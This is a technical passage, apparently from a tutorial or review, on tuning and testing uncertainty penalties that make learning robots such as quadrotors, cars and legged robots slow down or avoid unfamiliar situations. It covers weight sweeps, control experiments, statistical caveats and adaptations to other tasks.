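Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own method, with σ divided by its average in the data. On the same walking and running tasks, weights of 0.04 and 0.2 left the average score almost unchanged at 79.8 and 80.4. A weight of 1 lowered it to 73.1, and a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. The effect differed greatly between datasets, and on one for a hopping robot the best penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues chose settings by testing in the true environment, which a builder could not do safely with a fragile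 robot.

These results show that a penalty is not always necessary and that a large one can be harmful, but they do not apply directly to a drone in a strange building. The scores measure average reward in simulation, where a fall reduces the reward but damages nothing, and the Bayesian system succeeds by trying unfamiliar actions and remembering the results. Kahn and colleagues' planner has no such memory between planning cycles, and one fast collision could end the flight. Its penalty also still allows exploration, because a robot with no familiar alternative will enter the strange room slowly. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

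## Setting the weight on uncertainty

The uncertainty weight λ_STD corresponds to a known quantile only if the standard deviation σ is calibrated, and σ changes with the number of networks, the dropout rate and the environment. A user therefore can't calculate a good weight in advance or copy one from another robot, and has to choose it through experiments that measure the robot's speed when it crashes and how well it does its task.

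### A tuning procedure

1. Fix the highest crash speed that the robot can tolerate. A collision at speed v has the same energy as a fall from a height of v²/(2g), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 1.6 metres per second this is a fall of 13 centimetres, and at 0.6 it is a fall of 2 centimetres, so a few drops onto a hard floor give a first estimate.
2. Set the collision weight so that the planner is able to go that slowly. With the squared task cost, the speed never falls below v*/(1 + λ_COLL), whatever λ_STD is. For a target of 1.6 metres per second and a tolerable crash speed of 0.3, λ_COLL must be at least 4.3.
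3. Train the robot from scratch at several values of λ_STD, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Repeat each training run with different random seeds, and record the speed of every crash and the speed at which the robot finally does its task.
4. Plot crash speed against task speed, with one point for each value. Discard the values that led to crashes above the limit, and choose the one with the highest task speed from the rest.
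5. Repeat the sweep with a constant in place of λ_STD·σ. The constants should include the average size of the term they replace.

In step 4, the number of crashes above the speed limit is a better measure than the average crash speed, because a robot that adds fifty gentle bumps to one violent crash lowers its average without becoming safer. If 400 independent flights produce no crash above the limit, the true rate of such crashes could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence.

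Step 3 also includes λ_STD = 0, the setting most likely to break the robot. A builder can run the full sweep in simulation, then start the real robot at a high weight and lower it gradually. This works only if the simulated and real robots use the same kind of ensemble. Kahn and colleagues used fewer networks and a lower dropout rate on the real robots than in simulation, so a given λ_STD probably produced a different amount of caution in each.

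### The sweep on a simulated quadrotor

Kahn and colleagues followed most of these steps in their 2017 experiments. In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a cylinder of 20-centimetre radius. The planner planned 1.2 seconds ahead, or 60 centimetres at the target speed. Each experiment had 20 iterations of 20 flights, with retraining after every iteration, and they ran each setting with 5 random seeds.

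With λ_STD = 0, the quadrotor came close to its target speed but had fast collisions on the way. Raising λ_STD led to fewer and slower collisions. It also slowed learning, and at large values the quadrotor never reached the best task performance within its 400 flights.

### Why the constant penalty is the decisive comparison

A drop in crash speed does not show that σ is informative. Any positive penalty makes the planner slower, and a slow robot crashes gently. If σ were a random positive number with no relation to the camera image, raising λ_STD would probably still lower the crash speeds. A constant penalty slows the robot without any information about its surroundings, so σ can only do better if it is larger in the places where slowing down helps. (Whether σ actually tracks danger needs tests of its own.)

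The strange room and the familiar corridor from the earlier examples show the difference. Both have an average logit of −4. With λ_STD = 2, the planner adds 6 to that logit in the room and 1 in the corridor, an average of 3.5 across the two. The table gives the best speeds for the squared task cost with a target of 1.6 metres per second.

| Setting | Strange room (m/s) | Familiar corridor (m/s) |
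|---|---|---|
| No penalty, λ_COLL = 5 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| λ_STD = 2, λ_COLL = 5 | 0.30 | 1.29 |
| Constant of 3.5, λ_COLL = 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| No penalty, λ_COLL = 50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The constant makes the robot faster than it should be in the room and slower than it needs to be in the corridor. It should therefore do worse on both axes of a plot of crash speed against task speed.

Kahn and colleagues tried constants of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. With the first three, the quadrotor was no safer than with no penalty and performed its task somewhat worse. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at its task. They conclude that the ensemble's uncertainty reflects the quadrotor's surroundings and does more than slow it down everywhere.

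Surprisingly, adding a constant of 10 did not help, even though it would turn a logit of −4 into +6 and slow the robot almost as much as possible. This is probably because the network predicted a very low collision probability before many of the crashes. If its logit was −15, adding 10 gives −5, which is still a collision probability below 1%. Adding 100 makes P̃ practically 1 for every plan, so P̃ no longer distinguishes a clear path from a blocked one.

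Raising the collision weight λ_COLL is almost the same test as adding a constant to every logit. A small predicted collision probability is roughly e^f, where f is the logit, so multiplying λ_COLL by ten has about the same effect as adding ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to every logit. Matching an added constant of 10 would require multiplying λ_COLL by about 22,000. This fits a result in Kahn and colleagues' appendix, where raising λ_COLL without an uncertainty penalty did not reduce collisions and had no significant effect on final task performance.

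The sweep included no constants between 10 and 100, and a value of 20 or 30 might have given a reasonable compromise. A constant of 0.1 can change P̃ by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the lower task performance at that setting was probably due to chance. This suggests that the plots are still fairly noisy with five seeds.

A more serious problem is that σ shrank as the robot learned, while the constants stayed the same throughout training. Some of σ's advantage may therefore come from making the robot start slowly and speed up later, which a simple schedule could also do. A fairer control would use a penalty that is constant within each iteration and equal to the average penalty in the same iteration of a run with σ.

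Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, ran a control of this kind for a different use of σ. They trained a network to predict the future states of a four-legged robot, and used an ensemble's disagreement to decide how many steps ahead the network should predict during training. When they replayed the recorded sequence of lengths without consulting the uncertainty, the predictions were equally accurate to within the variation between seeds, so the benefit came entirely from the sequence itself. Zymla and colleagues reply that using uncertainty produced this sequence without manual tuning, which would also be a fair defence of σ in a planner. However, a prerecorded sequence cannot make a trained robot slow down in response to entering an unfamiliar room.

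### The real quadrotor and the real car

Kahn and colleagues compared λ_STD = 0 with λ_STD = 2 on a real quadrotor, a Parrot Bebop 2. It had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Every experiment started from the same six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and continued for five training iterations. They ran each setting five times.

With λ_STD = 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones. It also took longer to approach the target speed and had not reached it by the end of training.

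The experiment counted each takeover by the human pilot as a collision, so many of these collisions never took place. A fast approach leaves less time to react, so a careful pilot takes over earlier, perhaps in cases where the planner would still have turned away. This would add false collisions mainly to the setting without an uncertainty penalty, where the robot approaches faster. The bias is probably too small to explain a substantial difference between settings, but it makes the exact size of the difference unreliable.

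The real car had no pilot and no demonstrations, and it could hit obstacles at up to full speed. Its target was 1.2 metres per second in any direction. There were only two experiments with λ_STD = 0 and two with λ_STD = 1. Each had ten iterations of 20 short runs, about 15 minutes of driving in total. With the uncertainty penalty, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second. Final speeds were similar under the two settings, and almost 70% of the final runs had no collisions in either.

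Flights within one experiment share the same networks and training data, so the number of independent samples is closer to the number of experiments than to the number of flights. With five experiments per setting, there are 252 ways to divide the ten results into two equal groups. The probability that chance alone would give all five cautious experiments fewer fast crashes than all five others, or the reverse, is therefore 2 in 252, or 0.8%. This means there were enough quadrotor experiments to show a large effect. With two experiments per setting, there are only six ways to divide the results, and a perfect split would occur by chance one time in three.

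The car's result is weak even if we treat every run as independent. Each setting had 400 runs. For a 13% reduction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, more than about 210 of the runs without the penalty would have had to end in a fast crash. The car experiment shows that the method can run on a second robot without slowing it down much, but it gives very little evidence about whether the penalty made the car safer.

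All three tests also took place around one or a few fixed obstacles, and the final flights were in the same surroundings as the training. The tests are evidence about crashes during learning, which Kahn and colleagues set out to reduce. The researchers did not measure crashes in a building where the robot had not trained.

### How learning brings the speed back

At first, the networks' predictions differ in almost every situation, so the robot moves slowly and its first collisions are gentle. After each iteration, the robot adds the new images, planned actions and collision labels to its data and retrains all the networks. When the robot then faces a wall it has bumped into before, the networks all predict a collision, and the robot steers away. In open space they all predict no collision, so σ falls and the robot speeds up.

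A rough calculation shows why the robot needs more data to reach a given speed when λ_STD is higher. In simple statistical models, the standard deviation of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If σ does the same, doubling λ_STD halves the σ required to fly at a given speed, so the robot needs four times as much data. Neural networks may not follow this rule, but the direction of the effect agrees with the simulated sweep.

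The robot sometimes speeds up again too soon. In one experiment, the real quadrotor flew slowly without colliding in the first iteration, flew faster and collided in the second, and avoided the obstacle at high speed in the third. A few slow flights had evidently lowered σ for faster plans before the network could predict the outcome of those plans.

σ can instead stay high for fast plans that the robot has never tried, because the planned speed is an input to the network. Suppose the quadrotor has flown many times at 0.8 metres per second, where the average logit is −4 and σ is 0.5. With the same weights as before, this plan has a cost of 0.79. A plan at 1 metre per second with the same average logit has a lower cost only if its σ is below 0.82. If training on flights at 0.8 metres per second also brings σ below 0.82 at 1 metre per second, the robot moves up to that speed and can repeat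 the process. If it doesn't, the robot keeps flying at 0.8 and never collects the data that would let it go faster.

### Robots that stay too cautious

Kahn and colleagues suggest that something like this happened to the real quadrotor. Their planner looks for better strategies only by minimising the cost of the next plan, so it can settle on a poor but familiar way of flying. They also suggest another explanation, that σ may have been too large everywhere. These explanations would need different remedies, since a smaller λ_STD corrects for an inflated σ but may not be enough to make the robot try a new route.

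One remedy is to start with little caution and increase it later. Lütjens and colleagues found that penalizing uncertainty too heavily during training discourages exploration, so they raised their weight on the variance linearly from −50,000 to 200. A negative weight rewards uncertainty, and the weight is negative for 99.6% of this increase. Their robot therefore spent nearly all of this period favoring the movements it was least certain about and largely ignoring collisions. This is harmless in a simulator, but a fragile robot needs the opposite because its early collisions have to be gentle.

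*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a risk-averse policy on data collected by a second policy, which is optimized as if uncertain actions will turn out well. The second policy is also meant to stay within the safety limit, but its cost is estimated optimistically, so it can break the limit when the estimate is wrong.

A safer version lets the robot explore only while it can still retreat safely. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a conservative policy, made beforehand from old data or a simulator. Before each exploratory action, the robot adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. The estimate includes a multiple of σ at every step. If the sum is below the safety budget, the robot takes the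 exploratory action. Otherwise, it switches to the conservative policy.

The exploring policy trains inside a learned model of the robot, where it receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states. An imagined run ends as soon as the conservative policy would have to step in, so the exploring policy learns to avoid this when continuing would bring more reward. Wendl and colleagues prove that the robot stays within its budget with high probability in every episode, and that it eventually finds the best safe behaviour. The proof assumes that σ is well calibrated and that the conservative policy is safe. It also requires a large weight on σ. The weight includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when the discount on future costs, γ, is 0.99.

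Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a similar arrangement with a simple switch. Their camera-guided robot used its neural network in familiar kinds of environments, where it drove 50% faster than a safe baseline. It switched back to the baseline in novel ones so that it could safely collect new training data and improve.

All of these methods assume that the robot keeps learning. Many robots ship with a fixed network, so σ in an unfamiliar room will be as high on the thousandth visit as on the first. A delivery robot needs 100 seconds to cross an unfamiliar 30-metre hall at 0.30 metres per second, compared with 19 seconds at 1.6. If it never retrains, it will lose those 81 seconds on every trip. Slowing down may still be worthwhile as protection, but it no longer produces data that make the robot faster. The weight for a fixed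 network therefore needs its own sweep, in places that the training data do not cover.

Two studies found no benefit from penalising uncertainty while acting. *UBP2* (2026) describes a planner that seeks out uncertainty while it learns simulated manipulation tasks. When the planner penalised uncertainty during testing, its success rate fell from 86% to 51% on one task, from 36% to 6% on another and from 78% to 31% on a third. On a fourth it changed little, from 90% to 86%. The standard errors were as large as 24 percentage points, and the penalty was the exploration bonus with its sign reversed, so a smaller weight might have done less harm. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) penalises uncertainty when it re-evaluates stored experience for training. Also applying the penalty while acting did not improve performance on four simulated humanoid tasks. Both studies scored success at the task and did not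 count violent failures as worse than gentle ones.

### Sweeps on a four-legged robot

The effect of the weight is easy to see on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that several groups have used to test uncertainty penalties. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a network with five output heads to predict the robot's motion from recorded data. They then trained a walking policy entirely inside this model. At each predicted step, the policy received the usual reward minus the weight λ times the disagreement between the heads.

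With the uncertainty weight λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in imagination by exploiting the model's errors, but when tested outside the model, the robot collided with things or could not walk. At λ = 1, it walked well. At 2 and above, it often stood in place or made only small, useless movements. The useful range lay somewhere between 0.5 and 2, though Li and colleagues warn that other tasks may need a different weight.

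*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the right weight depends on the task. On a simulated running task with sparse rewards, too strong a penalty suppressed the benefit of imagined experience. On a simple task with a moving point, the weight made little difference.

The ANYmal robot could stop completely because the penalty in its reward has no upper limit. The reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate is at most 1.5 per step, so if walking raises λσ by more than 1.5 compared with standing, the robot is better off standing still. The penalty in Kahn and colleagues' planner has an upper limit, so their robot always keeps moving a little.

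Zymla and colleagues repeated the sweep in 2026 with their own model of ANYmal D. Raising the penalty from zero made the policy visit less uncertain states and earn less reward in imagination. It also narrowed the gap between the imagined reward and the reward in a physics simulator.

The best weight in the sweep is the one that earns the highest reward outside the learned model while staying within the limit on crashes. A narrow gap between imagined and simulated rewards is not enough, because a robot that stands still is easy to predict and will have a narrow gap even though both rewards are poor.

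*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows that a score can hide this problem. Singh made eight compressed copies of the model released by Li's group and trained policies in that model and each copy. The policies from the two most damaged copies never fell, because they stood still and ignored commands. They ranked third and fourth out of nine on the reward from the original training code. A later score that measured only how well the robot followed commands gave them 0.069, compared with about 0.6 for policies from the undamaged model.

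The audit also found that λ can multiply different quantities in a paper and in its code. Li and colleagues' equation subtracts a variance, but their released code uses a standard deviation, and the first author confirmed that the code is what they intended. If the heads' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 1 subtracts 0.1 in the code and 0.01 in the equation, so a program written from the equation with λ = 1 would apply a tenth of the intended penalty.

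Even a carefully tuned weight may be wrong for part of the planning horizon. Singh found that the spread between the released model's heads would have to be 6.6 times as large to cover 68% of actual outcomes one step ahead, and 31 times as large 100 steps ahead. A weight that suits the first step is therefore almost five times too small at the hundredth. A planner that scores long plans would need a separate correction for each step.

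In another of the audit's experiments, the penalty outweighed any reward the robot could earn by walking. The heads of a newly trained model disagreed more than those of the released one, so the same λ subtracted more at every step. When every further step lowers the total, the shortest imagined run scores best. Over 2,000 updates, the imagined runs shrank from 228 steps to one as the policy learned to end each run immediately. Singh attributes part of this to mistakes in how the new model was trained, but any system that can end a run early and subtracts an uncertainty penalty at every step could fail the same way.

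## Adapting the cost to other robots and tasks

Kahn and colleagues' cost function penalises uncertainty about whether the robot will collide, and the robot responds by slowing down. Both choices suit a drone among fixed obstacles, but a pedestrian can walk into a robot that has stopped, and a legged robot can fall over without touching an obstacle. Adapting the method therefore means choosing which prediction's uncertainty to penalise and what the robot should do instead of an action whose outcome is uncertain. The table lists these choices for six tasks.

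| Task | Uncertain prediction | Cautious behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a pedestrian | Probability of a collision | Steer away |
| Driving fast off road | Where the vehicle will be | Slow down near obstacles |
| Driving an unfamiliar car | Contact with the edge of the road | Drive slowly and turn wide |
| Driving in dense traffic | What the surroundings will look like | Stay in situations like the recorded ones |
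| Walking on uneven ground | Where the feet will land | Take another path |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | Costs after the planning horizon | Aim for states like earlier ones |

### Moving pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues simulated a robot that steers away from uncertain headings instead of slowing down. They kept the ensemble and the dropout samples but changed the predictor and the penalty. Because a single image does not show where a pedestrian is heading, their networks take a sequence of past positions and velocities as input. The networks are LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. Five networks with 20 dropout samples each give 100 predictions for every heading, and the computation took an average of 32 milliseconds per step.

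Starting training with a negative weight on the variance and gradually raising that weight helped in an experiment where a fixed obstacle stood close to the robot's starting point, directly between the robot and its goal. With a constant weight, the robot did not explore enough to find a way around, and 80% of runs still ended in a collision. With the rising weight, it learned to collide less often.

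The robot trained with one obstacle that cooperated in avoiding collisions. To simulate novel pedestrians, Lütjens and colleagues corrupted the robot's observations. In one test they added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres to the position and 0.5 metres per second to the velocity. In others they dropped 20% of the observations, or hid the position or the velocity completely. The table gives the sum of the variances over the 11 headings and compares the robot's collisions with those of a robot that ignored uncertainty.

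| Observations | Total variance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | About equal |
| Random errors | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% dropped | 1.93 | About equal |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The total variance rose in every test, but it does not predict how much the penalty helps. When observations were dropped, the total was the second highest, yet the penalty did not reduce collisions. The planner can use only the differences in variance between headings, which the total does not show.

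These tests also resemble a failing sensor more than an unusual person. When Lütjens and colleagues tested the robot with uncooperative pedestrians, its uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that such pedestrians may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative ones also walk in a straight line when they are far away. Their other explanation is that dropout underestimates uncertainty. In either case, the penalty would not make the robot more careful around someone who refuses to give way.

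The weights can also make an uncertain heading cost more than a certain collision. If half of the 100 predictions for a heading are 1 and the other half are 0, the variance is 0.25. With the final weights of 200 and 25, the heading costs 50 + 12.5 = 62.5, plus the travel time. A heading for which every prediction is 1 costs only 25 plus the travel time, so the planner would choose the certain collision. The same happens whenever the predictions are split between 0 and 1 and more than one in eight is a 1. Kahn and colleagues' formula avoids this because P̃ cannot exceed 1, so an uncertain plan never costs more than a certain collision at the same speed.

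*Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2019) uses a network that chooses the robot's speed and steering directly, without a planning cost. One of the network's inputs is an uncertainty for each beam of a laser scanner. A second network supplies this uncertainty by predicting the next scan and a variance, but such a variance may stay small in unfamiliar places. In simulated tests, groups of 20 robots crossed the same area, with the scanner's field of view narrowed from 180 degrees to as little as 60. At every field of view, robots with the uncertainty input collided less often than robots without it, but at 60 degrees they also got stuck more often.

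Two smaller tests by Fan and colleagues show the effects of too little and too much caution. A robot without the uncertainty input braked in front of an oncoming obstacle, and the obstacle hit it anyway. This supports Lütjens and colleagues' view that stopping is not always safe. A robot that received twice the estimated uncertainty kept further from the obstacle, but it hesitated repeatedly at the entrance to a narrow corridor and never went in.

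### Driving fast off road

The full-size vehicle in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* drives to a GPS waypoint without a map, and its main form of caution is still slowing down. Earlier versions of its software limited speed with hand-written rules based on how close or how dense the hazards were. These rules were hard to tune and worked poorly in new places. They also slowed the vehicle too much, because it was difficult to make them depend on the hazard's direction.

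Penalising uncertainty directly was also hard to tune, because the position of a fast vehicle a few seconds from now is always quite uncertain, even in an open field where this does no harm. The new planner instead predicts a normal distribution for the vehicle's state at each future step, computes the driving cost at a few points across this distribution, and applies a risk measure to the resulting costs. It has no separate term for σ, so uncertainty raises the result only if some of the points have a high driving cost.

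Suppose the vehicle drives between two trees with 1 metre of clearance on each side, and its sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. About 5% of the distribution lies beyond the clearance. If halving the speed also halves the standard deviation, this share falls below 0.01%, so slowing down is worthwhile. Without the trees, there is no risk of collision at either speed, so the vehicle can drive fast. A direct penalty on the standard deviation would slow it equally with or without the trees.

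The paper reports that the vehicle drove faster and more safely with this planner than with the old rules, over miles of varied terrain and with almost no retuning. But the planner's model mainly estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which may stay low on a surface the vehicle has never encountered. The paper suggests making the model one member of an ensemble, which would add an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

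A racing vehicle in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) slows down according to a hand-written rule. A classifier predicts the direction of the road ahead, and the rule sets the speed from the entropy of the prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible directions. The rule has five tiers. When the entropy is between 2.2 and 2.3, for example, the vehicle drives at 90% of the speed it would otherwise choose. Such a rule is simple to add to an existing controller, but an engineer has to set every threshold, and at a given entropy the vehicle slows by the same percentage whether the edge of the track is near or far.

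### A vehicle unlike those in training

People drive an unfamiliar rental car carefully until they learn its width and how sharply it brakes. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce this behaviour with a method called CARL. It first trains an ensemble of networks on many simulated variants of a robot, where failures do no harm. The networks learn to predict the robot's motion and whether it will reach a catastrophic state, such as touching the edge of the road. The planner then controls a new variant, for which a catastrophe ends the attempt, and the networks continue training on the new data.

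Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to score a plan. The reward-based score averages only the worst half of the predicted rewards, which is the CVaR at 50%. The catastrophe score is

$$R_\lambda = R - \lambda g$$

where R is the ordinary average reward. To compute g, the planner finds the share of networks that predict a catastrophe with a probability above 50% at each step, and adds up these shares over the plan. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10,000 times the number of networks, so a single network that predicts a catastrophe at a single step lowers the score by at least 10,000. The reward for completing the driving task is only 100. In effect, the planner first looks for the plans with the fewest predicted catastrophes and uses the reward only to choose among them.

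The reward-based score and the catastrophe score can select different actions. Suppose five networks each make two predictions for a tight turn and two for a wide turn. For the tight turn, four networks predict a reward of 90, and the fifth predicts contact with the kerb and a reward of 40. All five predict 65 for the wide turn. The tight turn has the higher average reward, at 80, and the higher average over the worst half of the predictions, at 70. The reward-based score therefore still selects the tight turn, while the catastrophe score selects the wide one.

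The driving test used simulated cars that had to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. In training, the cars' widths varied between 0.05 and 0.10 in the simulator's units. When the car was 0.15 wide, it cut the corner and touched the edge under a planner without caution. When the planner used the same networks with the catastrophe score, the car drove more slowly, took a wider turn and completed it. Sometimes it turned very wide, backed up and finished the turn. When the car was 0.20 wide, it got around the corner only with the catastrophe score. With the other methods, it touched the edge in almost every attempt.

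The networks probably did not detect that the wide car was unfamiliar, because width is not one of their inputs. Before the first attempt, they make the same predictions for a car of width 0.20 as for one of width 0.05. The initial caution probably comes from the wider training cars, from which the networks learned that some cars touch the edge from a given position. This caution acts as a safety margin for every car, and data from the new car then adjust it. This explanation also fits the finding that the catastrophe score did slightly worse than a planner without caution on widths from the training range.

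The margin can be too large. When Zhang and colleagues counted a network as predicting a catastrophe at a probability of 25% instead of 50%, the car often did not turn and sometimes hit a different edge of the road that it had not encountered in training.

The reward-based score did poorly on two other tasks. One was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each training variant had one disabled joint, and the new variant had a disabled front foot. A catastrophe occurred when the head touched the floor. After ten attempts, the best reward was about 1,400 with the catastrophe score, nearly 1,200 without caution and 750 with the reward-based score. Zhang and colleagues explain that avoiding low rewards was not enough to keep the head off the floor.

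The training probably contributed to this. Training runs continued after a catastrophe and the planner looked only ten steps ahead, so the predicted reward did not account for the attempt ending or the reward the robot would lose as a result. Averaging the worst half of these predictions makes the robot avoid gaits with variable rewards, which may include the fastest ones, but does not specifically protect its head. The reward-based score did work well for balancing a pole on a cart, where a falling pole directly lowers the reward. When the pole was three times as long as any in training, both scores kept it up longer than the other methods did, but it still fell in nearly every attempt.

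In the other task, a simulated hand had to rotate two balls in its palm. It dropped them more often with the reward-based score than without caution, across the ball sizes tested. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this result. The predicted reward included a large penalty for a drop, so the explanation for the half-cheetah does not apply. The cause may be that this task used only three networks, each predicting a single outcome. The worst half then depends on one or two networks, which makes it a noisy estimate. However, the catastrophe score worked well with equally few networks, so the cause remains uncertain.

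### Staying in familiar situations

A robot can also respond to uncertainty by avoiding unfamiliar situations altogether. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) takes this approach with a car that learns only from recordings. The recordings were 45 minutes of traffic-camera footage of a highway, with 5,596 vehicles. One network learned to predict how a top-down picture of a car's surroundings changes after each action. A second network, the driving policy, then learned to drive entirely inside these predictions.

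A policy trained this way can exploit the prediction network's mistakes, much as the walking policies for ANYmal did. To prevent this, Henaff and colleagues add λU to the driving cost at each predicted step, where U is the variance of the prediction over several dropout samples. The network represents the unpredictability of other drivers with a random input. They keep that input the same for all the dropout samples, so U measures only epistemic uncertainty. A penalty that included the other drivers' unpredictability would discourage driving in traffic at all.

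The next table compares policies trained with and without the penalty. In the test, the car had to reach the end of a stretch of highway without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted driving cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty U | 1,081 | 0.4 |
| Average distance driven (m) | 15 | 169 |
| Reached the end | 0% | 74% |

The policy without the penalty had the lower predicted cost but never reached the end, because it had found actions for which the predictions were favourable but wrong. Even a car that kept its speed and direction did better, succeeding 16% of the time. The human drivers in the recordings all reached the end. The other cars in the test followed recorded journeys and did not react to the tested car, which probably made the task harder than real driving.

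The finished policy does not compute U while it drives. The penalty trained it to stay in situations like those in the recordings, where it brakes, accelerates and steers to avoid other cars. If it still ends up in an unfamiliar situation, it cannot detect this and slow down.

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, apply a similar penalty while the robot acts. They subtract βω from the predicted reward of each plan, where β is a weight and

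$$\omega = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\bar\sigma_t^2}$$

Here σ_t² is the variance of the predicted state t steps ahead, and σ̄_t² is its average in earlier predictions for the same number of steps. This calculation is done for each state quantity, and the results are averaged. Predictions normally diverge more the further ahead they reach, so dividing by the usual variance keeps the last steps of the horizon from dominating the penalty.

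The uncertainty penalty was tested on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Before the ensemble was trained, all data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side was deleted. The planner with the penalty spent less time in the deleted range and earned less reward than the planner without it, although it had no explicit instruction to avoid that range. The experiment shows that the penalty makes the cart avoid unfamiliar states, but not that this makes it safer, because a pole that leans 7 degrees to one side is no closer to falling than one that leans 7 degrees to the other.

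### Where the feet will land

For a legged robot, the uncertain quantity can be the position of the next footstep. Singh and colleagues turn the ensemble's uncertainty about this position into a cost map. For each foot, they average the variances of the three predicted coordinates, multiply the average by a scaling factor and cap the result at 100. They then place a bell-shaped hill of this height on the map at the foot's predicted position. Where hills overlap, they keep the higher value. In simulation, an MPPI planner sums the map's values along each candidate path.

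The networks take the commanded velocity as an input, so the same ground can be familiar at a low speed and unfamiliar at a high one. A planner could use this to choose a lower speed, but the map stores only one cost for each position. Slow and fast plans therefore get the same penalty at the same point, and a higher weight on uncertainty makes the robot take a different path rather than slow down.

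In ten simulated runs over mixed terrain, Singh and colleagues compared their uncertainty map with an obstacle map, which marked only obstacles above a fixed height, and a roughness map, which marked rough ground. For each run, they computed a cost from how close the robot came to losing its balance, once for the predicted footsteps and once for the actual ones. The feasibility error is the average difference between the two costs. Over the ten runs, it was 26.4 for the obstacle map, 25.0 for the roughness map and 16.6 for the uncertainty map.

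The uncertainty map's error was 37% lower than the obstacle map's, but excluding one run reduces the difference to 22%. The uncertainty map's error was lower than the obstacle map's in all ten runs and lower than the roughness map's in eight.

A low feasibility error means that the networks predicted the robot's stability correctly, but the robot may still have been unstable. If it stumbled exactly as predicted, the error would be zero. The cost also jumps at the point where the robot loses its balance. A stability margin of +0.001 gives a cost of about 91, but a margin of −0.001, which is worse, gives a cost of about 1. A tiny error in the predicted margin can therefore produce a large feasibility error.

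On a real Unitree Go1 robot, the uncertainty map showed a higher cost near a low ramp that the other two maps did not mark as a hazard. This shows that networks trained in simulation can respond to a real obstacle, but the demonstration did not include a count of falls.

### Costs beyond the planning horizon

A planner with a short horizon ignores whatever happens after it. Many planners compensate with a terminal cost, an estimate of all the later costs from the state in which the plan ends. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions*, learn this estimate with a Gaussian process and use

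$$\mu + \kappa\sigma$$

as the terminal cost, where μ is the predicted later cost and σ is the epistemic uncertainty about it. With a positive κ, the planner prefers plans that end in states similar to those in its data. With κ = 0 it uses the prediction alone. A negative κ makes uncertain end states look cheap, so the planner explores them. On a fragile robot this would be dangerous, since nothing in the formula makes the robot explore slowly.

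Li and Lee tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor, where the controller had to hold a product's concentration at a target value despite random disturbances. Across five random seeds, the squared error with κ = 3 was 77% to 86% lower than with the same controller and no terminal cost. Most of this improvement could come from μ, because the comparison removed both parts of the formula.

Li and Lee also compared κ = 3 with κ = 0 and κ = −3. They improved each controller in several rounds, training each new version on data from the previous one. They rejected versions that did worse than the best one so far, but only in the runs with κ = 3. This selection explains the steady improvement they report for κ = 3, whatever the effect of the uncertainty term.

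Their summary measure adds to this advantage, because it uses each run's error just before its first increase. By this measure, the error fell to 19% of its original value with κ = 3, to 54% with κ = 0 and to 71% with κ = −3. But in one of the five seeds, the error with κ = 0 rose several times and then reached 0.39, below the 0.47 with κ = 3. To find out whether penalising uncertainty helped, Li and Lee would have to apply the same selection to all three settings.

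## Testing whether the uncertainty signal tracks danger

An uncertainty penalty makes a robot safer only if σ is high where the robot's predictions are dangerously wrong. It fails if the networks in an ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, because the robot then flies at full speed towards something it has never seen. It also fails if the networks disagree about something harmless, because the robot then slows down or turns away unnecessarily, perhaps towards a real obstacle. Changing λ_STD corrects neither failure, so a builder has to test for both.

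### Networks that agree on a wrong prediction

Suppose a quadrotor that has never seen a glass door approaches one with a corridor behind it. Its networks return logits with an average of −8 and a σ of 0.5. With λ_STD = 2, the adjusted logit is −7, P̃ is 0.1%, and the robot flies at the door at almost its full 1.6 metres per second. Raising λ_STD to 16 would increase P̃ to 50% and slow the robot to 0.46 metres per second. But it would also slow the robot to 0.27 metres per second in the familiar corridor from the earlier examples (average logit −4, σ = 0.5).

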